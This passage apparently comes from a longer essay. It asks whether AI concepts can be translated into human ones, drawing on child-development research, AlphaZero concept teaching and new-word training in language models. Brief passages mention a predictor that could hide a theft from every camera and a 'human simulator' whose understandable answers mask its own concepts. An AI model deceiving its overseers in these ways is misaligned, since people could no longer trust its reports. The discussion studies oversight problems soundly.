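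The opposing view is that similarity to people should rise until a system reaches human skill, then level off or fall. A system that predicts better than people must draw some distinctions that they do not, and training that rewards results, with no human text to imitate, does little to keep its distinctions close to human ones. The usual example is AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing itself. The levelling-off that Koepke and colleagues found is consistent with this view, but they measured agreement between language and vision models, which could stop rising without either kind of model becoming less like people. Shani and colleagues found that BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, matched human categories at least as well as models 100 times larger. This is evidence against the idea that larger models simply match people better, but it does not show that greater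 skill makes the match worse.

The two sides may be right about different concepts. A system could come to share nearly all of our everyday categories while also acquiring others that we lack, much as a physicist who learns about heat and temperature can still say that the soup is hot. Most comparisons with people use common words and familiar objects, where we should expect agreement. To test whether superhuman skill widens the gap, researchers would have to compare systems' concepts with those of human experts in a field, and repeat the comparison as the systems overtake the experts.

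## Whether conceptual change is a fair comparison for AI

In subjects where an AI system predicts better than anyone, the case for expecting translation to fail rests largely on an analogy with children and past scientists. The argument runs as follows:

1. People who have different theories of a subject have locally incommensurable concepts of it.
2. AI systems have theory-like models of the world that differ from ours.
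3. So parts of their concepts will fail to translate into ours.

The first premise is only about people, so the conclusion also requires assuming that the failure is caused by a difference in theory and not by something else about the people involved. The first premise is also too strong. When astronomers proposed the planet Neptune to explain disturbances in the orbit of Uranus, their theory of the solar system changed, but the word "planet" kept its meaning. An astronomer who had never heard of Neptune could understand the proposal. A new theory makes terms untranslatable only when it changes a group of connected concepts, as Lavoisier's did. If this happens only sometimes, the argument shows that some of an AI's concepts may fail to translate. How likely that is depends on how closely the AI's case resembles the human ones.

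### Do children have theories?

Past scientists wrote their theories down, but psychologists disagree about whether children have anything like a theory, and children's concepts support the first premise only if they do. Carey thinks they do, as does Stella Vosniadou, who studies children's ideas about physics and astronomy. In *Conceptual Change from the Framework Theory Side of the Fence*, Vosniadou and Skopeliti (2013) describe a young child's physics as a "framework theory", a loose system of categories that the child uses but could not state. Children expect anything they put in a category to have all the properties of that category. Young children class the Earth as a physical object, for example, so they expect it to be solid, to stay still and to rest on something.

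Andrea diSessa, who studies how students learn physics, thinks that beginners have "knowledge in pieces", meaning hundreds or thousands of small explanatory ideas that each come to mind in particular situations. One such idea is that more effort produces a larger effect and more resistance produces a smaller one. Özdemir and Clark (2007), in *An Overview of Conceptual Change Theories*, warn against treating this as a theory of random, independent elements, because the pieces interact in ways that limit how a student can interpret a situation.

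The two sides have tested their views by studying what students mean by "force". Ioannides and Vosniadou asked 105 children and teenagers 27 questions about force and motion. They found four main meanings of "force" and a few combinations of these, and almost 90% of the participants kept to a single meaning or combination throughout. diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, followed the same method closely but did not find this consistency. When the researchers added new situations, students' answers changed systematically with features that the four meanings left out. The researchers conclude that a few meanings cannot describe students' ideas, though those ideas are not chaotic.

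They also cite an experiment by Ranney in which people predicted the paths of a pendulum bob that comes loose and a trapeze artist who lets go, both in mid-swing. Only 20% gave matching predictions. Even when people said the situations were fundamentally similar, only 31% of the paths they drew were the same. In another study they cite, students' predictions varied with the situation but their explanations were fairly consistent, so how consistent people appear depends partly on whether the experimenter asks for predictions or explanations.

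Vosniadou and Skopeliti accept that students often contradict themselves, but they attribute much of this to teaching. A child who thinks the sun goes behind the mountains at night may hear in school that the Earth turns, and simply add this to the old explanation. Clark (2014), in *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence*, found differences between students of different grades and academic majors in Turkey but none between two Turkish cities, which fits the idea that schooling matters. However, if teaching can explain any inconsistency, only children who have had no science lessons can really test the theory view.

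The mixed answers that Smith and colleagues got with steel and aluminium blocks also fit either view. A child could have one idea of heaviness in the hand and another of heaviness for size, and the previous block could determine which comes to mind. The better evidence for a theory is that children's answers about density went together, though imperfectly, with their beliefs about whether a tiny piece of matter weighs anything. There would be no particular reason to expect separate pieces of knowledge to change together.

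### Theories and pieces in a network

Carey told six-year-olds that dogs and flowers have "golgi" and asked what else has it. Some children included inanimate objects, and Carey took this as evidence that they lacked the concept of a living thing. diSessa and Sherin ask how we know that adults have the concept. We can name the task of telling living things from other things, but this does not show that a single mental structure performs it. Several structures that we have no words for could do it together.

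At least some networks seem to have knowledge in pieces. The language models that compared 110 cm with 1.2 m seemed to combine one cue from the numbers with another from the units, so no single quantity in the model corresponded to our concept of length. But a language model can also state Newton's laws and solve problems with them, which diSessa's beginners cannot do. A network trained on text may therefore have both a large stock of fragments and many theories learned from human writers. The second premise requires a theory-like model that differs from ours, and neither the fragments nor the learned theories quite meet that requirement.

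The two views also lead to different expectations about translation. If a system has a theory, its unfamiliar concepts should form a small group and behave consistently. An interpreter could work out what the system means by "force" from a few questions, then use that one explanation to understand many of its sentences and predict its other answers.

If the system has knowledge in pieces, each piece may translate easily, as "more effort produces more effect" does. The difficulty is the number of pieces, each with its own conditions of use. For the idealised child, the meaning of "heavy" depended only on whether the question was about lifting or about material. If a system's use of a word depended on ten such yes-or-no features of the context, a complete account could need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries. The answers to a few questions would reveal little about the rest, much as a person's prediction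 about the pendulum reveals little about their prediction for the trapeze. No term would be untranslatable in Kuhn's sense, but someone trying to learn what the system believed would still have no usable translation.

### Learning words from people

The most obvious objection to the second premise is that language models learn from human words, so their concepts should match ours. Carey considers the same objection about children. Children hear only adult language, and no adult teaches them a word like "principle" in its old chemical sense, so it is hard to see how they could come to speak a different language from adults.

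Her answer is that children already have concepts when they start learning words. A child has to guess what a word means, and the guesses come from those concepts. A child who distinguishes things that act from things that don't may attach "alive" to the things that act, and so call the sun alive even though no adult does. The child's language therefore depends both on what adults say and on how the child already understands the world.

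This reply does not carry over directly to a language model. Vosniadou and Skopeliti cite evidence that infants already distinguish things that move by themselves from things that don't. A language model starts with random numbers and forms its concepts from the same text that teaches it the words, so it has no earlier concepts to attach the words to. It also gets much more correction than a child, whose unusual use of "baby" may go unnoticed. Training adjusts a language model whenever it predicts text badly, and a model that used "alive" as a four-year-old does would predict biology textbooks badly.

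But this correction applies only to the model's predictions. Any internal arrangement that predicts the text equally well gets the same score, just as Kuhn's two physicists could use "mass" the same way after learning it through different laws. Learning from human text is a good reason to expect a model to use our words as we do, but a weaker reason to expect it to rely on the same distinctions in other tasks, such as predicting the result of an experiment.

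Carey's reply applies much better to a system like the SmartVault's predictor, which learns from video before a reporter attaches words to its concepts. If none of these concepts matches "the diamond is in the room", training will still attach the phrase to something that gives the right answers to the training questions. A language model that later learns a task by trial and error is an intermediate case. It learns our words first, but it may then form new distinctions for the task, and nothing ensures that its use of those words will reflect them.

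### Votsis on concepts and features

Votsis, in *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*, compares conceptual change in science with changes in the features that neural networks use. He finds that scientists and engineers work in much the same way. Both express their models in mathematics, though scientists do not always, and both try out different relations between quantities. Both find that a model's success depends on which quantities they choose, and they reshape the ones that work badly or introduce new ones. Engineers do some of this by feature selection, which keeps the input variables that help most with prediction, and some by feature extraction, which turns the existing variables into a smaller set of new ones.

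Votsis also describes four differences:

- Scientists have tended to prefer simple equations, while networks can fit extremely complicated relations, and often fit more complicated ones than they need.
- Software can test combinations of features automatically, while scientists often have difficulty seeing which concepts contribute to a theory's success.
- A concept can be empty, as "phlogiston" was, but a feature is by definition something measurable.
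- Scientists may improve a concept by changing what it applies to, as when "planet" lost the Sun and gained the Earth. Feature extraction instead tries to preserve the variation in the data.

He suggests that engineers could borrow this last method from science, under the names "feature expansion" and "feature contraction".

Votsis mainly uses "features" to mean the variables in a data set, which people usually choose. His comparison is therefore only indirect evidence about the distinctions a network forms internally, which are the ones that matter for the second premise. The claim that features cannot be empty would also be doubtful for internal features, such as the "animal" dimension in VGG-16, which responded to cages as well.

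His point about preserving variation has a consequence for translation that he does not discuss. Suppose a data set gives the weight and volume of many objects, and an engineer takes the logarithm of each. Suppose too that the two logarithms have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9. Principal component analysis, one of the extraction methods Votsis describes, replaces them with two new variables, which are proportional to their sum and their difference. The sum measures how big and heavy an object is overall, and it accounts for (1 + 0.9)/2 = 95% of the variation. The difference is the logarithm of density, since

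log(weight) − log(volume) = log(weight/volume),

and it accounts for only 5%. An engineer who keeps just the first variable loses density and is left with a blend of weight and volume.

This blend resembles an undifferentiated concept, but it comes from a rule for compressing data rather than a theory of matter. A machine's concepts can therefore differ from ours without any difference in theory, so the human cases are a poor guide to where they will differ.

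### No common history or body

Black built on Fahrenheit's experiments and used thermometers that descended from those of the Florentines. A historian can follow the steps from "degree of heat" to the separate concepts of heat and temperature, and can use the later theory to explain why the earlier one worked when it did. Children's concepts likewise develop into adult ones. An AI system's concepts share no comparable history with ours, except where it has learned them from our texts. An interpreter cannot count on finding intermediate stages between our concepts and the machine's, because there may never have been any.

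People also have similar bodies, so an adult who wonders what a child means by "heavy" can pick up the same block and feel it. Vosniadou and Skopeliti think children's early categories last because everyday experience keeps confirming them. Adults have that experience too. A language model has never lifted anything, so an interpreter loses one of the usual ways to find out what an unfamiliar word means.

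### The machine as the adult

In all the documented cases, the interpreter has the later theory. Carey already distinguished dead from inanimate when she talked to her daughter, and historians of the Florentine academy distinguish heat from temperature. Carey observes that people who doubt her claims about children tend to assume that an adult can represent everything a child thinks, even if the child cannot represent everything the adult thinks. When an AI predicts better than people do, people trying to interpret it may be in the position of a child trying to interpret an adult.

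An experiment by Vosniadou and Skopeliti gives some idea of what this could be like. They asked 79 third and fifth graders at a school near Athens to explain day and night. Each child then read one of two short texts, recalled it, and explained day and night again. In one text, night came because the sun went down behind the mountains and the moon came up. In the other, it came because the Earth rotated. The texts were about equally long and easy to read.

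Only seven of the children gave the scientific explanation at the start. Those who did could easily recall the text about the mountains, although it contradicted their own view. Among the children who started with an unscientific explanation and read the scientific text, all but one distorted it. One third-grader, Peter, wrote afterwards that when the Earth turns, the sun moves and goes to another country. The text was simple enough for him to read, but he fitted the new information into an explanation in which the sun still moved.

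A group of seven is very small, so the children's ease with the text about the mountains is weak evidence that translation is easier for the side with the better theory. The distortions are stronger evidence that a true explanation in familiar words can leave people with a false belief. If an AI had a better theory than its questioners, they could misunderstand a true answer in the same way and not notice.

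### Old concepts beneath new ones

The argument from analogy treats each side as having a single set of concepts. Research by the psychologist Andrew Shtulman suggests that educated adults often have more than one. In 2012 he and Joshua Valcarcel published an experiment in which, as Bonar, in *Science Fact or Fiction*, describes, 150 undergraduates judged 200 statements true or false as quickly as they could. The statements covered ten subjects, including matter and thermodynamics, with five concepts in each and four statements for every concept. These are the four for density:

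| | True in science | False in science |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition agrees with science | Steel is denser than foam | Foam is denser than brick |
| Intuition disagrees with science | Cold pennies are denser than hot pennies | Ice is denser than water |

Learning science does not seem to erase earlier intuitions. In all ten subject areas, students were slower and less accurate on statements where science and intuition disagreed, which should not happen if the intuitions were gone. According to *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016), this effect appeared for 86% of the 50 concepts.

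*Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) reports an earlier version with 65 students. For statements about matter, students were correct 90% of the time and took an average of 3.2 seconds when intuition agreed with science, compared with 61% and 3.7 seconds when it did not. For thermodynamics, the figures were 85% and 3.6 seconds when the two agreed, and 61% and 4.2 seconds when they did not.

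Later studies found the same delay. Shtulman and Harrington tested 104 students and 48 older adults, whose average age was 65. Conflict with intuition slowed correct answers by 0.36 seconds among the students and 0.69 seconds among the older adults. The ten science professors among the older adults were more accurate than the others, but their delay of 0.46 seconds was not reliably shorter. In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young (2024) tried to remove the delay in two experiments, with 100 and 138 students. Showing scientific pictures, such as force diagrams, between the statements made answers more accurate but no faster. A seven-minute lesson narrowed the gap in accuracy from 10 to 4 percentage points, but it did not shorten the delay any more than practice did. Barlev (2015) used a similar method in *Core intuitions about persons co-exist and interfere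 with acquired Christian beliefs* to study how believers' intuitions about people interfere with what they have learned about God.

*Bundles of Contradiction* (Shtulman and Lombrozo, 2016) concludes that "concepts do not always change; they sometimes proliferate". Shtulman and Lombrozo see this as a challenge to Carey, Chi and Vosniadou, whose accounts of conceptual change seem to imply that new concepts replace old ones. Vosniadou and Skopeliti, however, accept that early ideas about physics survive even in experts.

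A delay alone is weak evidence that an old theory survives. People may take longer to agree that coral is alive than that fish are alive just because coral is a less typical living thing. Shtulman and Harrington concede that the conflict could be between separate beliefs instead of whole theories. They favour theories because the delay affects most concepts in each subject and also occurs in scientists. But a separate old belief for each concept would produce the same pattern, and a scientist could keep these beliefs alongside a coherent theory.

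Research on people with Alzheimer's disease provides more direct evidence that childhood ideas survive in some form. Without time pressure, patients tend to say, as young children do, that the sun and the wind are alive and that flowers are not. Healthy people of the same age don't say this.

Weight and density show a similar conflict. Shtulman and Young describe experiments in which adults judged whether a wooden ball or a lead ball was more likely to float. They chose the wooden ball, but took longer when it was large and the lead ball was small. As in the experiments by Kloos and colleagues, size or weight interfered with adults' use of density.

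A language model that can write about burning in either Priestley's terms or Lavoisier's resembles these adults in some ways. It has incompatible ways of describing the same thing, and the prompt can affect which one it uses, much as the force diagrams made a scientific answer more likely. But adults learned their intuitive concepts first, and these keep interfering with the scientific ones. A language model usually meets old and new theories mixed together in its training text, so there is no obvious reason for the older ones to interfere more. Any interference would be more likely to show in the model's probabilities than in its speed, as when an irrelevant temperature of 18 °C made a model less confident that a force was 18 newtons.

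A more important difference is that an adult's intuitive and scientific concepts both influence the adult's own judgements, while a model may use some concepts only to imitate people who wrote with them. A model's ability to write like Priestley is no evidence that it would use phlogiston to predict what a candle will do. Likewise, a model could have all our present-day concepts but rely on others of its own for its best predictions. It could then answer every question in words we understand without using those other concepts, as a human simulator does.

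## Learning the other side's concepts instead of translating them

People can learn a foreign concept even when their own language has no words for it. Kuhn said historians do this with old scientific terms. Someone who had learned a machine's concepts could understand its answers without a translation. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning in children, who regularly acquire concepts they cannot define in the words they already have. Researchers have now taught chess players some of a chess program's concepts and trained new words into language models.

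### Placeholder words

Carey, in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, calls this kind of learning "Quinian bootstrapping", after the philosopher W. V. Quine. It starts with words or other symbols that the learner can only partly interpret using existing concepts. These placeholders get most of their early meaning from their relations to one another. The learner then fills them in by modelling, which includes drawing analogies, imagining extreme cases and generalising from examples.

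In *Learning incommensurate concepts*, Clatterbuck and Gentry illustrate the placeholder stage with the philosopher Ned Block's memory of his first physics course. He met "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" all at once. He learned how the words were related and how to use them to calculate the right answers, but he never learned definitions of them in terms he already knew. A student who knows only that force equals mass times acceleration can tell that these are three different quantities, and that the same force accelerates a larger mass less. This rules out some interpretations of "mass" but leaves more than one possible.

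Carey's most detailed example is counting. American middle-class children can recite the number words shortly after their second birthday, but at first the list means no more to them than "a, b, c". They learn what "one" means first. A child at this stage who is asked for two objects hands over two, three or four at random. The child learns "two" seven to nine months later, then "three" and sometimes "four". Even infants can keep track of three or four separate objects, and Carey thinks this ability gives the first number words their meaning. The child then notices that each step along the list matches adding one object to a set, and concludes that this holds for the whole list, so nobody has to teach "five" and "six" separately.

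Unlike children, who get their placeholders from adults, scientists have to invent them. Johannes Kepler coined the term *vis motrix* for whatever the Sun gives off that moves the planets, and filled in the idea over several years by comparing it with light and magnetism. Newton's concept of gravity descends from Kepler's, but it explains why planets depart from constant velocity rather than why they move at all.

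### Teaching density

For a child who does not separate weight from density, the formula *D* = *W*/*V* (density equals weight divided by volume) is a placeholder. Most such children also lack a concept of volume, so they can read the formula only as "something equals something divided by something". Carey describes how a curriculum by Carol Smith gives the formula meaning.

Pupils begin with facts they can state in their own terms, for example, that a larger piece of the same material gives a higher reading on a scale. A thought experiment then challenges their idea of weight. They say one grain of rice weighs nothing, but they know 50 grains weigh something. They also use a balance sensitive enough to weigh a fingerprint, which shows that an ordinary scale can read zero for something that has weight.

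Pupils next use the boxes of dots, at first only as a puzzle in which they calculate the number of boxes, dots, or dots per box from the other two numbers. Later the boxes represent volume, the dots weight, and the dots per box density. If each box is a cubic centimetre and each dot a gram, 24 g of steel fills 3 boxes with 8 dots in each, while 24 g of aluminium fills nearly 9 boxes with just under 3 dots in each. Pupils can see how a small object can weigh as much as a large one.

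*Using Conceptual Models to Facilitate Conceptual Change* (1992) reports two studies of lessons that used computer models to teach weight and density. In one, 18 sixth graders had eight lessons, and in the other, 22 sixth and seventh graders had 16. Before the lessons, most pupils did not consistently separate weight from density. The lessons helped some of them but not others, and the longer course seemed to work better. The pupils who gained most already had some idea that they needed two quantities.

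The education research organisation TERC compared a similar approach with ordinary science teaching in grades 3 and 4. According to TERC's *Comparisons with the Control Students*, by the end of grade 4, 68% of the pupils in its programme reasoned correctly throughout at least one of two density tasks, compared with 44% of those who had standard lessons. The difference was not statistically significant for either task alone. The pupils with standard lessons had hardly changed since the end of grade 3, despite being a year older and having had another year of teaching. TERC did not interview them at the start of grade 3, but their school test scores were at least as good as the other group's. Carey also cites a 1997 study in which lessons with such modelling worked better than closely matched lessons without it, which suggests that hearing the new words and seeing the phenomena are not enough.

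### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a truly new concept. Clatterbuck and Gentry set out his argument in steps, roughly as follows:

1. All learning consists of testing hypotheses.
2. To learn a concept is therefore to confirm a hypothesis about what it means.
3. Nobody can confirm a hypothesis that they cannot represent.
4. If a learner's existing concepts cannot define the new concept, the learner cannot represent the hypothesis.
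5. So nobody can learn a concept that their existing concepts cannot define.

Fodor also thought that most concepts we express with a single word, such as "doorknob", can't be defined in simpler terms. He concluded that people must be born with these concepts or acquire them in some way other than learning. If he was right, people could learn a machine's concept only when they could already define it, and they could use that definition as a translation.

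Carey accepts that all learning, described abstractly, involves testing hypotheses against evidence, but she denies that the learner must be able to state the right hypothesis at the start. A child who repeats *D* = *W*/*V* has a symbol for density before having the concept. Through modelling, the child gradually gives the symbol meaning, until they can state and test claims that they could not before.

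The philosopher Georges Rey objected that Carey's account of counting is circular. To notice that the next number word goes with one more object, he argued, a child must already have the idea of "one more", which is what the child is supposed to be learning. Jacob Beck replied in Carey's defense that the child needs only a procedure for matching sets object by object, and need not represent what the procedure does. On Beck's account, the child gets the idea of "one more" by comparing the results.

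Clatterbuck and Gentry try to make the process more precise by borrowing from machine learning. They picture concepts as regions of a space whose dimensions are qualities such as height and weight. Similar things lie close together in this space. Someone can learn a new category by marking off another region. A more radical change replaces the dimensions, which also changes what counts as similar.

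Suppose a learner hears one word for the points (1, 0) and (0, −1), and another for (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). No straight line separates the two groups, because the second surrounds the first. But if the learner replaces the *y* dimension with *z* = *x*² + *y*², the first group has *z* = 1 and the second has *z* = 9, so any cut-off in between separates them. The learning procedure produces *z* from the labelled examples, so the learner doesn't need to have considered it as a hypothesis beforehand. After the change, the learner can no longer distinguish (0, 3) from (0, −3), because both have *x* = 0 and *z* = 9.

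There is some evidence that words help people separate categories in this way. Clatterbuck and Gentry cite an experiment by Gary Lupyan and colleagues in which people learned which of two similar kinds of imaginary alien to approach and which to flee. Those who heard a nonsense name for each kind learned faster and made fewer mistakes, although both groups saw the aliens equally often. In another experiment they cite, macaques learned to choose the larger of two arrays of dots and the later of two symbols in a list of 21. Their reward was a matching number of drops of juice. Their errors increased with the size of the numbers when they compared dots, but not when they compared symbols. The monkeys could also compare a symbol with an array of dots the first time they tried.

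This answers Fodor only in part. The new dimension *z* is a formula in *x* and *y*, so the old concepts define it, even if the learner never considered the definition. A child with concepts of weight and volume could reach density the same way, but many of the children in question lack the concept of volume. Clatterbuck and Gentry also suggest that a word such as "mammal" can become a new dimension that moves whales away from fish. To classify an animal that nobody has labelled, the learner would still have to start from features they can already detect. Clatterbuck and Gentry explain only how such learning could be possible, and do not claim that children learn to count this way.

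### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero taught itself to play chess better than any human, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately recover many human chess concepts from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

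They treated a concept as a direction *v* in the network's internal space. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it chose with ones it rejected. If *z*ₜ⁺ is the network's activity at step *t* of the chosen continuation and *z*ₜ⁻ is its activity at the same step of a rejected one, they looked for a *v* such that

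*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ is higher than *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step.

For plans that avoid something, they reversed the comparison. They preferred directions that use few of the network's units, to keep out irrelevant information. They also focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, since those positions were more likely to involve ideas AlphaZero learned late in training.

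A chess player can't learn from a list of numbers, so the researchers collected "prototypes" of each concept, which are positions where the same direction separates the chosen plan from the rejected ones. They first used these to teach an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of a concept's prototypes. They trained this student on some of the prototypes, tested it on the rest, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter for teachability removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

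To check for novelty, the researchers tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from the patterns of activity that grandmasters' games produce in the network, and then from those produced by AlphaZero's own games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining directions, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

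All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They solved the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then solved new puzzles. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated or described the concept in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
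|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it is so small. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves, although they think players at this level are less prone to this. The student programs were compared with a group trained on random AlphaZero positions, but the grandmasters had no similar comparison group, so it is unclear how much of their improvement came from the particular concepts.

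One of the puzzles shows what a player would need to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later it gave up its queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, usually valued at six together. The sacrifice works because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, and without that pawn move White would be losing.

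Schut and colleagues describe this concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They admit that their descriptions may miss some of its depth, and that it is unclear exactly what its examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

The grandmasters' better scores on new puzzles show that they had learned something they could use, but not necessarily AlphaZero's concept, because a rough rule such as "provoke a weakness before you attack" might produce many of the same moves. A better test would use cases where the concept and the rule give different answers, as with the steel and aluminium blocks. Researchers could show players the same queen sacrifice with and without the advanced pawn, and ask when it works and why.

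### The case for new words

Schut and colleagues taught the concepts through examples, so they didn't have to name them. But chess players who want to discuss an idea usually give it a name, such as "fork" or "pin". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin words for machine concepts, and also for human concepts they want to teach to machines. Their premise is that people and machines divide the world into different concepts.

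Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim give several reasons for using words. A useful word is neither so specific that people rarely need it nor so general that it conveys little, so looking for words helps researchers find a workable level of detail. Words can also be combined in new sentences. And a new word makes people less likely to assume that the concept is a familiar one. For example, a unit in a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment. The same precaution would have helped with VGG-16's "animal" dimension, which also responded to cages.

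Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts, while others expect these concepts to converge as models grow. To those who want a complete map of a network's circuits, they reply that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not understand how it works. To those who want an exact description without any abstraction, they reply that some abstraction is necessary, since nobody would study a machine's intelligence atom by atom.

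The remaining view is that we need no new words because we can always write a longer description. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that this may be possible for any concept, but argue that such a description would be too cumbersome, as talking about houses would be without the word "house", and would not combine as easily with other words. This is a good argument for coining words, but it doesn't support their title's claim that our existing vocabulary is not enough. People without a word for houses could still describe one, just as an earlier chemist could describe carbon-14. To support the title, they would need a machine concept more like the child's "heavy", which no combination of adult words expresses.

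### Training a new word into a frozen model

In October 2025, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the idea in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, using Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. They froze the model's existing parameters and added one word to its vocabulary. The new word's embedding started as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word, either "accurate" or "single".

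Each training example was a question followed by a request for the kind of answer the new word named. It came with one response that showed the intended concept and one ordinary response that did not. Training adjusted only the new word's embedding, to make the intended response more likely. Each of seven concepts had 2,100 examples based on 700 questions.

They measured success as the share of a gap that the new word closed,

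(*x* − *b*) / (*t* − *b*),

where *b* is the model's usual score, *t* the score of the training responses and *x* the score with the new word. For single-sentence answers, the model usually wrote 42.9 sentences and the training responses averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of the gap, which brought the average down to about 2 sentences.

The researchers then asked the model what the new word meant. It had never seen a definition but described the word for wrong answers as marking "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To test a description, they substituted it for the new word in the prompt and measured whether it had the same effect. They tested one-word synonyms from the model and longer descriptions by a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had read the first model's replies to 12 questions. The table gives the share of the gap that each closed. A figure above 100%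 means the effect was stronger than in the training responses.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Most common synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
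| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The average of 83% for long descriptions may overstate how well the model can explain its own words. The model answered the questions with the new word in the prompt, so its replies could show the behaviour as well as describe it. Gemini could then have worked out the word's effect from the style of the replies. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word for frequent use of "like".

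Many of the synonyms also resemble the word whose embedding the researchers started from. For frequent use of "like", they started from "single", and the model gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". For short answers, they started from "accurate", and the model gave "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". These synonyms may reflect the starting word more than anything the model learned in training.

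In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, and its list included "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same instruction reduced the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never encountered the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated to the original but that has a similar effect on models.

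The two models may not be using "lack" to mean "brief". When the researchers asked for a "lack" answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma named three ingredients and added "Repeat". That answer is short, but it also leaves out nearly everything a cook needs. A person might also guess that a "lack answer" should have something missing. The substitution test counts sentences, which can't distinguish a request for brevity from a request for an inadequate answer. It therefore shows that two expressions have a similar effect on sentence count, but not whether they mean the same thing.

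The seven concepts in the table are also human ones chosen by the researchers, so the study mostly shows that people can teach a model a new word for something they already understand. One further experiment came closer to a machine concept. The researchers trained three new words together, one for short answers, one for answers containing more numbers, and one for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. People cannot recognize this last property just by reading an answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. When the researchers asked for all three properties together, the new words scored 0.48 on a combined measure, against 0.39 for examples. Gemma could thus use the word for "more probable", but the experiment did not show why Gemini assigns some answers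 a higher probability.

### Many concepts at once

People learn slowly even when a teacher already understands the concept. TERC describes its pupils' progress over two years as a "long-drawn process". The grandmasters worked through 12 puzzles per concept, counting repeats, and each took considerable time. At that rate, 1,000 concepts would take 12,000 puzzles.

Schut and colleagues could divide their 13 concepts among four people because each concept could be studied separately. That would not work for concepts that depend on one another. In TERC's *Conceptions of Treatment Students on the Grade 3 Pre-Interview*, pupils who lacked a concept of density also had almost no separate concept of volume, little understanding of measurement, and almost no idea that fractions are numbers. Carey reports that children who know that numbers can be divided forever also understand that every part of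 an object has weight, while children who think of numbers only as whole numbers do not yet understand this. Progress in either subject predicts progress in the other. A pupil therefore has to learn many of these concepts together. Some are hard even for adults, and according to Carey, half of the college-bound students who take the SAT do not understand fractions and decimals.

Learners also need to start close enough to the new concept. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because they expected that only players at the limits of human knowledge could learn what AlphaZero had found. If a machine concept depends on several others that nobody has, there may be no expert close enough to learn it, and people would have to learn those concepts first.

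They would also need a way to check their progress. Pupils can weigh things, and the grandmasters could compare their moves with AlphaZero's. The owners of the SmartVault have no such check for a plan that hides a theft from every camera.

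## What an honest answer is when the concepts do not match

People who have not learned a system's concepts will still want to ask it questions. To see how it could answer honestly, suppose a member of the Florentine academy asked a modern physicist which has more heat, a litre of water at 30 °C or a 200 ml cup of water at 80 °C.

To him this is one question. To her it is two, with opposite answers. The cup has the higher temperature. To compare the heat, she works out how much each would give up in cooling to 0 °C. A kilogram of water gives up about 4.19 kilojoules (kJ) for each degree it cools, so the amounts are

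litre: 1 × 4.19 × 30 ≈ 126 kJ,

cup: 0.2 × 4.19 × 80 ≈ 67 kJ.

The alcohol in a thermometer would rise higher in the cup, but the litre could melt about 380 g of ice and the cup only about 200 g.

Her answer about heat depends on her choice of 0 °C. If the water cooled only to 20 °C, room temperature, the litre would give up 42 kJ and the cup 50 kJ. The litre gives up more only if the final temperature is below 17.5 °C. Even with the modern concept she has to name a reference temperature, but she has the words to do so.

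### Five possible replies

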